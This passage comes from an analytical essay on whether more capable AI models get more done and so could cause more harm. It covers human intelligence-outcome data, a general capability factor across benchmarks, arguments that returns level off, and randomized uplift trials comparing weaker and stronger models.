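It is also unclear how long a lack of hands-on knowledge will remain a barrier. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view was that AI doesn't remove the problem because new tools require new expertise. Models have improved a lot since then, and controlled trials with novices can now test this claim directly.

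### When ability and restraint come apart

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, applies the distinction between motive and ability to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that anyone able to release a plague today is probably highly educated, with a stable personality and a promising career, and so is unlikely to want to, but that an AI model could give the same ability to a "disturbed loner" who has the motive but not the skill.

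In the invented example at the start of this section, this would raise the chance of success from 1% to 25% for the 1,000 people per million with low ability and harmful intent. Harmful acts in that group would rise from 10 to 250 per million people. If a lack of equipment still stopped nine in ten of those who would otherwise succeed, the figure would be 25, or 2.5 times the original.

Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that people who want to kill indiscriminately may lack the patience for a months-long project, even with an AI model to guide them, or may prefer other kinds of violence. He says he has rarely seen anyone raise this objection, and replies that a lack of patience or interest is flimsy protection because motives change and a single exception could be catastrophic. He also concedes, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that many terrorists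 are "at least relatively well-educated". This fits the Palestinian data and weakens the claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Aum's leaders kept returning to biological weapons for years after repeated failures, which is evidence against relying on impatience. But Aum was a wealthy organisation, so its persistence is weak evidence that a loner would persist.

The low crime rate among intelligent people therefore can't show that a more capable AI model will do less harm. Much of people's restraint may come from having careers and families to lose and from fear of prison. A malicious user may have none of these reasons for restraint, and a model has no career or family, so its restraint has to come from its training and safeguards. A developer who wants to know whether capability adds danger should measure how much more people achieve with a stronger model when they are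 trying to complete a harmful task or a safe substitute for one. Average harm across all users would be less useful because it would mostly depend on how few users intend harm.

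## Deciding how far the human evidence carries over to AI

Among people, average success keeps rising with ability well past an IQ of 120. This is evidence about AI only if models have something like g, so that results on one set of tests predict performance on other tasks. Success also has to keep rising with ability above the human range, where nobody has measured it.

### Does AI have a general factor?

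Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance between models. If that sum accounts for most of the variance, the models differ mainly along a single dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the share of variance that the equivalent sum typically accounts for in people.

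The newest analysis finds a much higher figure for AI. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. No other component was larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but it also used Artificial Analysis data, so it doesn't independently confirm Zhu's result.

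The percentage of variance that the first component explains depends on how varied the tests are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used 39 benchmarks, including video and computer games, and its first component explained only about half the variance. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. A 2023 study of 29 models found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight from 60 models. Still, general capability clearly accounts for much of the variation in scores. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, so a maths score predicts a coding score almost as well as it predicts another maths score.

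Krakauer argues that the factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened, as developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, a group of just four models. Zhu's much larger sample shows no sign of a collapse, though it uses different benchmarks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

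### Samples of related models

Psychologists try to test people who are independent of one another, but AI models are often closely related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models, many of which are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of originals. If 4,000 entries came from 50 originals and relatives behaved almost identically, the true margin of error would be about nine times as wide as one calculated by treating every entry as independent.

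Hardy and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model and still found a strong general factor, which increased steadily with model size. Duplicates don't seem to create the factor in Zhu's data either. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor on the same open leaderboard is largely a proxy for model size. This matters more for isolating a specific ability, such as mathematical reasoning, than for setting a risk trigger. If making a model bigger improves nearly everything it does, a regulator can treat the result as general capability whatever the cause. But the pattern could change once developers start improving models in other ways.

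Time is a more troublesome shared cause because it can produce a general factor even when there is no general ability. For example, developers might work separately on twelve unrelated skills, with each skill improving every year by one standard deviation, measured among models released at the same time. If a sample's release dates were spread evenly over five years, any two skills would have a correlation of 0.68, and the first component would account for 70% of the variance.

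To check for this, Krakauer subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. In the invented example, this would reduce the correlations to zero. In Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points. So release dates explain part of the general factor, but probably not most of it.

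That still leaves two explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI calls them "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. The contingent explanation is that developers with large budgets work on each skill separately because customers want all of them.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the opposite end. This hints that a model's strengths depend partly on what its developer concentrates on, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and exceptional maths didn't follow automatically.

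This is the most important open question about using the general factor as a risk trigger. If the factor is deep, a rising index is a warning about dangerous skills that nobody has tested. If it is contingent, a developer could raise the index by training a model to code without making it better at virology, or the reverse. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual skill, but outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Developers know what they trained on, so they could run this test, ideally with skills they had deliberately left out of training.

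### Uneven abilities

Many researchers think AI abilities are too uneven for a single score. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that AI helps people with some tasks and makes them worse at others, that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, and that extra reasoning can lower accuracy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with errors that few people would make. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even humans are truly general.

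AI models can be much better at some tasks than others and still show a strong general factor. If three models score 90, 92 and 94 on coding, and 10, 12 and 14 on reading diagrams, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet all three code well and read diagrams badly. The factor describes only how the models differ, so it leaves out the strengths and weaknesses they share.

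A regulator can therefore know how models rank on an index without knowing what any of them can do. Employers can guess a lot about a person from a few test results because they know which human abilities usually go together, but a regulator can't assume that an AI model that codes like an expert also troubleshoots laboratory work like one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, so a model that fails at something trivial may still be dangerous.

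Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study resemble paid work. Zhu predicted each of these from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. This gain is small and depends on the statistical method (it reversed with methods based on decision trees). But even when a single average score explains 77% of the variance, a typical prediction misses by almost half a standard deviation.

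Rankings at the very top are unstable. After Hardy and colleagues adjusted for differences in how people had trained and submitted the models, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was still there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. An index can also underrate specialized models. Epoch AI itself warns, in a passage that *Frontier Lag* quotes, that narrow models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain".

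Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks is weaker evidence of trade-offs between abilities than it looks. After removing the first component, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The variation around that average is more informative. Competition maths and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were simple arithmetic problems and coding.

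### Above the human range

People disagree about how much of the range of possible intelligence humans cover. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. If he is right, using human data to predict the effects of AI far more capable than humans means extrapolating well beyond the data.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human ability spans a wide range. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to improve from an amateur's rating of 1,300 to the world champion's 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the worst.

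Most of these examples are board games, and language models have improved much faster on some tests. In Krakauer's data, scores on a competition maths benchmark rose by 34 percentage points a year. Also, the time a machine takes to cross the human range measures how hard each level is to build, not how much each level changes the world.

AI Impacts gives another reason to doubt the link between human and machine slopes. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving on the human brain were extremely hard. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but adding a random part rarely makes it better. Differences among people may therefore mostly reflect the harm done by small faults, which is a poor guide to what a better design could achieve.

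Even excellent human data can't establish the shape of the curve at ability levels above the human range. Ability here is measured in standard deviations from the human average, and the outcome is a score that averages 50 among humans.

| Ability | Straight line | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 69 |
| 6 | 110 | 92 |
| 10 | 150 | 98 |

About 95% of people fall within two standard deviations of average. In that range the two curves differ by at most about one point, so most human studies couldn't distinguish them. At ten standard deviations, one curve predicts 50% more than the other.

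It isn't clear what "ten standard deviations" would mean for an AI model. IQ is based on rank, so the scale stops at about 195, the score of the most able person among eight billion. There is also no way to convert between IQ and an AI index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if the length of task a model can complete were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

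The slopes measured in humans also hold constant some things that vary in AI. A brilliant scientist has one body and the same 24 hours in a day as everyone else, while a developer can run a model faster or run thousands of copies of it.

The human evidence is still useful against the argument in Chollet's 2017 essay, which relied on a plateau among people that the large studies didn't find. The lack of a plateau removes a reason to expect AI's effects to level off, but it doesn't show that they will keep rising, and the slope for AI has to be estimated from data on AI.

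### Arguments that returns level off

#### Chollet's optimality bound

Chollet's newer argument doesn't depend on human data. In March 2026 posts, quoted by the economist Noah Smith in an essay republished by Asia Times, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how efficiently a mind turns information into skill and that nothing can be more than 100% efficient. He accepts that even smart people are slightly below this limit. He also accepts that machines will be faster and have better memory, but thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

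A bound probably exists, but the argument works only if people are close to it. If a perfect learner needed 100 examples to master some task and a talented person needed 125, no machine could be more than 1.25 times as efficient as that person. If the person needed 10,000, a machine could be up to 100 times as efficient. Chollet's comparison with making a ball rounder assumes something like the first case, and the posts that Smith quotes contain no measurement to support that assumption.

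#### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error". No amount of intelligence can remove this error because the outcome is partly random. They think trained people are already near the limit in many areas, and that chess, where computers far surpass people, is an exception. An article in Lawfare argues that prediction has a similar limit because the same situation can lead to several different futures.

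Forecasters, for example, often measure their error as the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, the lowest possible average error is 0.21, which a forecaster gets by always saying 70%. A weaker forecaster who always says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so about 95% of that error is irreducible.

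But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better information reveals that half of these events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. The smallest possible error then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. A more capable system might find such information, or notice that data everyone already has is important. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, replies that reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts, so a system still needs contact with the world.

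A small improvement in accuracy can also be worth a lot. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 60 cents, someone who knows that the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract.

The argument is much weaker for tasks with little randomness. Sosin's own examples of areas where AI does extremely well are coding and maths, where answers are easy to check. Much of hacking is like this, since an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt to break into a system has worked.

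#### Physical bottlenecks

Kording and Marinescu give the most precise version of the argument. Their model combines physical input P (such as machines and manual work) with intelligence I to produce output Y:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ represents the importance of the physical input. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like an oven and a recipe, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

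With equal weights (τ = 0.5) and an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI / (P + I). If physical input P stays at 1, output Y is 2I / (1 + I).

| Intelligence | Output | Gain from a small further increase, per unit of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.02 |
| No limit | approaches 2 | approaches 0 |

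Doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 raises output by a third, but even infinite intelligence could never double it.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for these inputs. Kording and Marinescu take a value of 0.6 from research on how easily machines replace workers in US manufacturing. With that value and equal weights on the inputs, the ceiling is 2.8. Raising σ to 0.9 lifts the ceiling to 512, even though the inputs are still complements. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

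The ceiling also depends on the weights. If σ is one half but the physical share is only 10%, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10. A cyberattack needs little physical input from the attacker, so under this model there is less reason to expect a low ceiling there than in farming or construction.

The paper also cites evidence that returns to intelligence diminish in practice, but most of it is indirect. The Swedish earnings data sort men by income, so they can't show what men gain from extra ability. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year, which means that each additional researcher achieves less, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone. It doesn't show whether abler researchers would achieve more. The paper mentions a possible exception in computing, where patents have become more innovative since the 1980s. It suggests that intelligence may bring better returns when people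 use it to improve machine intelligence, the case that matters most for predicting AI progress.

Applying the economic model to a risk trigger is also difficult because I, the total amount of thinking that goes into production, can grow either when AI models get more capable or when there are more of them. Even if the economic model is right about the economy as a whole, a regulator can't use it to determine whether a better AI model is more dangerous than an extra thousand copies of the old one.

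### Copies, speed and machines

Smith accepts that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns but expects AI to have very large effects anyway. People can build more data centres and run more models at once, whereas the supply of human minds depends on birth rates. Computers also work quickly and can hold huge amounts of data in memory.

This is a good reply to Chollet, whose bound applies to the efficiency of a single mind. It is a weaker reply to Kording and Marinescu, because copies add to I, and the ceiling stays the same unless someone also increases P, for example by building robots. If both inputs double, so does output. How fast the ceiling rises then depends on how fast physical capital can grow. In the United States, it grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, the ceiling would double in about 21 years. Smith expects better batteries to help robots spread.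 Kording and Marinescu point out that industrial robots became about 80% cheaper between 1995 and 2025, but that their price is now falling more slowly.

Smith also suggests that AI could collect tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill whose absence hampered several weapons programmes. His example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chip-making machines depend on thousands of small tricks that no single employee knows in full. Sensors and cameras could record the work, and AI could then find the tricks that matter. If this worked, it would lower one barrier to building weapons, but it is still a conjecture.

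Harm can keep growing after performance at one task reaches a ceiling, whatever caused the ceiling. For example, better models might raise the share of targets who fall for a fraudulent message from 2% to a maximum of 4%. With 10,000 targets, the number of victims would at most double, from 200 to 400. But if copies of the model can contact a million people, there would be 40,000 victims at the same 4% success rate. Defenders can run copies too, so the real increase may be smaller.

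Attackers can also use physical capital that belongs to other people. They can cause a blackout by getting into the control system of an existing power station, without having to build one as an electricity producer would. Growth models describe production, so the bottlenecks they identify may slow destruction less.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

AI's progress in maths counts against the expectation that humans are near the limit. In 2026, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and Smith reports that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Chollet had allowed that individuals fall short of his bound, and Narayanan and Kapoor had expected some exceptions like chess, so none of them had ruled this out. But maths and coding are much bigger exceptions than a board game, and both are useful for building better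 AI.

People who expected very capable AI to transform the world almost at once have also been wrong so far. Smith, who thinks that artificial general intelligence has already arrived, says that most people still live much as they did before, employment has not been greatly disrupted, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. This fits both the idea of physical bottlenecks and the view of Ruxandra Teslo, a writer he quotes, that governance and other frictions are slowing the effects. If frictions are the cause, they can ease as firms and governments adapt, whereas a true physical ceiling would stay until physical capital grew.

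Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, sets out forecasts that sceptics share with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Both camps expected most existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, and AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The second forecast still has more than two years to run.

The clearest test is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters are close to the best humans in accuracy and improving rapidly. It predicts that they will either level off near that accuracy within a year or two or pull far ahead. Both sides would expect AI to be close to the best humans at this stage, so the result is still open.

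Settling it will take many questions. If an AI system gave the correct 70% in the earlier example and a human team said 60%, their average errors would differ by only 0.01, and random variation in a small sample would be much larger than that. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Both sides would also need to answer at the same time with the same information, or the comparison would partly measure who had more recent news.

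## Measuring whether stronger models get more done

How real-world results change as AI becomes more capable is easiest to estimate for useful work, because people do it openly and researchers can run trials on it without endangering anyone. Most of these trials compare people with and without AI. That helps an employer decide whether to buy it, but someone setting a risk trigger needs to know what changes when a stronger model replaces a weaker one.

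### Random assignment to models

The most direct way to measure whether stronger models get more done is to give many people the same task and randomly assign each person a weaker or stronger model. Both groups will then have about the same mix of skill and motivation, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance must come from the models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, piloted this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model. They used either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

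This kind of speed-up depends on how quickly the weaker group is still improving near the end. Suppose the Opus group has cut the script's running time by 50% after four hours and by 52% after eight. If the Fable group reaches 52% after four hours, it is twice as fast, but its result after four hours is only two percentage points better. The gap in results after equal time therefore matters as well as the time needed for equal results.

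Active human time also excludes the hours when the model works alone. If Fable 5 works longer between instructions, it can save its user effort without finishing the job sooner. That matters a great deal to a company short of researchers, but less to someone who wants to know how soon a result will arrive.

The pilot used only one task, and it was a favourable one because anyone can check whether a script is faster by running it. It also compared only two models, so the result could still be 1.8 even if usefulness had levelled off somewhere between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Detecting a levelling-off requires at least three models, preferably spread evenly over a capability index. The models may also differ in speed or in how often they ask for guidance, so the result may not reflect capability alone.

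Small trials of this kind are imprecise because people differ a lot in how fast they work. If completion times typically vary by a factor of two between people with the same model, ten people per group would give a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.3 around a speed-up of 1.8. With 40 per group, the interval would be about 1.3 to 2.4. The pilot was mainly meant to try out the method, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than METR's full studies.

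The method would be much more informative if researchers repeated it. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving people a fixed set of tasks with every new model. It estimates that 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field. It suggests comparing the results with estimates of how long each task takes without AI. Including the same older model in every round would give a better baseline, because people also get better at using AI. If they finish faster with the old model in the second round, that speedup shows how much of the improvement didn't come from the new model.

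### Comparisons with no AI

METR's earlier trials randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. In the first, a small trial in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed that result on the assumption that the true effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, the results of repeated trials could range from 55% less time to 193% more.

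In a February update, METR (2026) reported that it was probably missing data on the most active AI users, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. It attributed this mainly to programmers expecting more from AI, although it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers also said they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents.

Selection like this can create a false plateau. Suppose programmers refuse to enter any task on which they expect AI to cut the time by more than half. They hold back 10% of their tasks with an old model and 50% with a new one. AI cuts the time by 60% on those tasks and by 20% on the others. The trial would show a 20% saving for both models, while the true average rises from 24% to 40%. Random assignment to two good models largely avoids this, because nobody has to give up AI.

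Offering people free access to AI is less intrusive than forbidding them to use it. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to the coding agent Claude Code. None had already adopted such agents. Over the next six months, those given access began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

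The lack of extra papers is hard to interpret because many people in the control group also used AI. With free access, 42% of researchers used it for data analysis and 39% for checking the robustness of results, compared with 35% and 28% without free access. If AI lets each user write 20% more papers, but free access leads only 10 in every 100 researchers to start using it, the group's output rises by 2%. By the same arithmetic, the 14% estimate looks surprisingly large. Either Claude Code also helped people who would have used another AI tool, or the estimate is partly luck.

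Scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, but this comparison is even weaker evidence because productive people may be quicker to try new tools. Surveys also rely on respondents' guesses about how long the work would have taken without the tools. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but adds almost no extra value if the reader needed only one.

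Developers have large records of what people ask their models to do, so researchers don't have to guess how the models are used. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. These records show which tasks people think are worth trying with a model, but not what they would have achieved without it.

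### Paid freelance projects

Researchers can also count how many jobs an AI agent completes without human help. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to do this, because it was unclear how gains on benchmarks translate into economic value. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

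The middle rows of this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last two rows come from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Projects out of 240 | Automation rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | −3.1 |
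| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | −1.7 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 50 each | about 21% | −1.3 |
| Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

The first increase, from six projects to ten, could easily be chance, but chance can't explain the increase from 38 to 99. Usefulness on this kind of work therefore didn't level off before Fable 5.2. Some of the improvement may come from the agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a long job, because the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 stronger scaffolding. It would have to run Opus 4.6 with the new scaffolding as well to separate the scaffolding's effect from the models'.

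Whether the table shows a steepening curve depends on how far apart the models are in capability. Fable 5.2 is at the top of both main composite indices, so they agree with the table on the top model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, with a score of 65, and that it and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch index. Going from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 added 18 projects, and going from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 added 61. If the capability gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 on an index is 3.4 times as wide as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, all three models lie on a straight line. If it is 1.8 times as wide, they fit an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Only a ratio below 1.8 would mean that returns are steepening even after allowing for the S-curve.

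Three models are too few to establish the curve's shape, especially when they come from one developer. Scaffolding, effort settings and errors in the index could each shift a point enough to change the apparent shape. The curve will also eventually flatten as it approaches the 100% ceiling.

The index also counts a project that just misses the professional standard the same as a complete failure. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On pass rate alone, all six would look alike, and a reader might conclude that performance had plateaued when no model had yet reached the minimum standard. Graded scores would show whether the better models were getting closer to the standard.

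Automated checks can also overstate how much usable work a model does. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. If the rejection rate were the same for every model, a model with twice as many passing changes would still produce twice as many usable ones. If better models also write cleaner code, the benchmark understates their advantage.

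In the table, Fable 5 completed 3.8 times as many freelance projects as Opus 4.6, but in METR's pilot, people worked only 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The tasks and units differ, so the numbers needn't match. Still, one would expect a smaller gap when a skilled person can correct the weaker model's mistakes.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Unlike a freelancer, who hands over a finished file, a biologist with a promising idea still has to test it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research.

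The gains didn't extend to experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would reduce a saving of seven hours to at most about five and a quarter.

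How hard it is to check a result depends on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a proposed solution almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments that laboratories can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science.

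A better model can still help when laboratory time is short. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and two of them are right. A model that doubles the number of ideas would only lengthen the queue, but one that is better at choosing among them might raise the success rate from 10% to 15%, so that the same 20 tests yield three discoveries. We don't know which of these is happening, because Codreanu and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seem worth considering. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them towards safer projects, which might mean more successes but less important ones.

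### Why national figures can stay flat

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, during which AI models improved greatly. This figure alone is not enough to conclude that better models no longer make a difference.

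Productivity growth is a poor test of whether stronger models get more done, as a rough calculation shows. If 40% of workers use AI for 10% of their hours, and it saves 30% of the time in those hours, the whole economy saves 1.2% of its working time. A much better model that saves 45% would raise this to 1.8%. If firms took two years to switch, the improvement would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide that, and nobody knows what growth would have been without AI.

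Also, 2.1% is a growth rate. If AI had saved 1.2% of working time in both years, it would have contributed nothing to growth between them, even though workers would have benefited in both.

Adoption can make a model's improvement look smaller or larger than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A stronger model does nothing for people who don't use it. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. That could have doubled the total benefit even if the agents hadn't improved.

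Delay could explain the missing papers in Anthropic's trial. If a study takes 18 months from start to submission, projects that began because of the free access will produce no papers within six months. If these extra projects are as good as the others, then a year later the group with free access should be submitting about 14% more papers. If it isn't, people have probably abandoned the extra projects or run short of time for writing and revision.

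Bottlenecks reduce the effect for good, unless people reorganise the work. A July note from METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall gain in research output, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. As in Kording and Marinescu's model, σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. In the table, β is assumed to be one half.

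| Speed-up in coding | Overall gain, σ = 0 | Overall gain, σ = 0.5 | Overall gain, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.18 | 2.83 |
| 64 times | 1.97 | 3.16 | 8.00 |

When σ is 0, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Going from an eightfold to a 64-fold speed-up in coding then raises output by only 11%, so a study of coding would correctly find a huge improvement, and a study of finished research would correctly find almost none. When σ is 1, the same improvement nearly triples output. The three columns barely differ at a twofold speed-up, so data from weak models can't show which of them is correct.

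### How to read a claim about stronger models

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's July note, Thomas Kwa argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what the company's individual researchers achieve. Readers can judge such a claim by asking what varied, over what range, and at what level the effect was measured.

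Between the two dates the models improved, but staff also learned to use them, and the company's tools and projects changed. Isolating the effect of capability requires a comparison in which the model changes and little else does. If people could choose their own model, or which tasks to enter, those choices may have caused the difference.

A large average gain over the range from no AI to the models of 2026 is compatible with a plateau near the top, because most of the gain could have come from the early models. It helps to check which models are the weakest and strongest in the comparison, and whether there is at least one in between. The newest models are becoming difficult to place in that range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

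The quantity measured here is merged code, an intermediate product of research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work (σ) is 1, eight times as much code corresponds to 2.8 times as much research. The increase in research would be smaller if AI-written code is longer or less useful than the code people wrote before. An effect measured on one task, a whole project or a company's output can't be used to infer the effect on the others without an estimate of how they are related.

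Even researchers with good access to a company may not be able to make that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic then redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning its research teams to use either its newest model or the previous one for a few months, then counting how many of their planned experiments they finish.

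## Measuring whether stronger models make harm more likely

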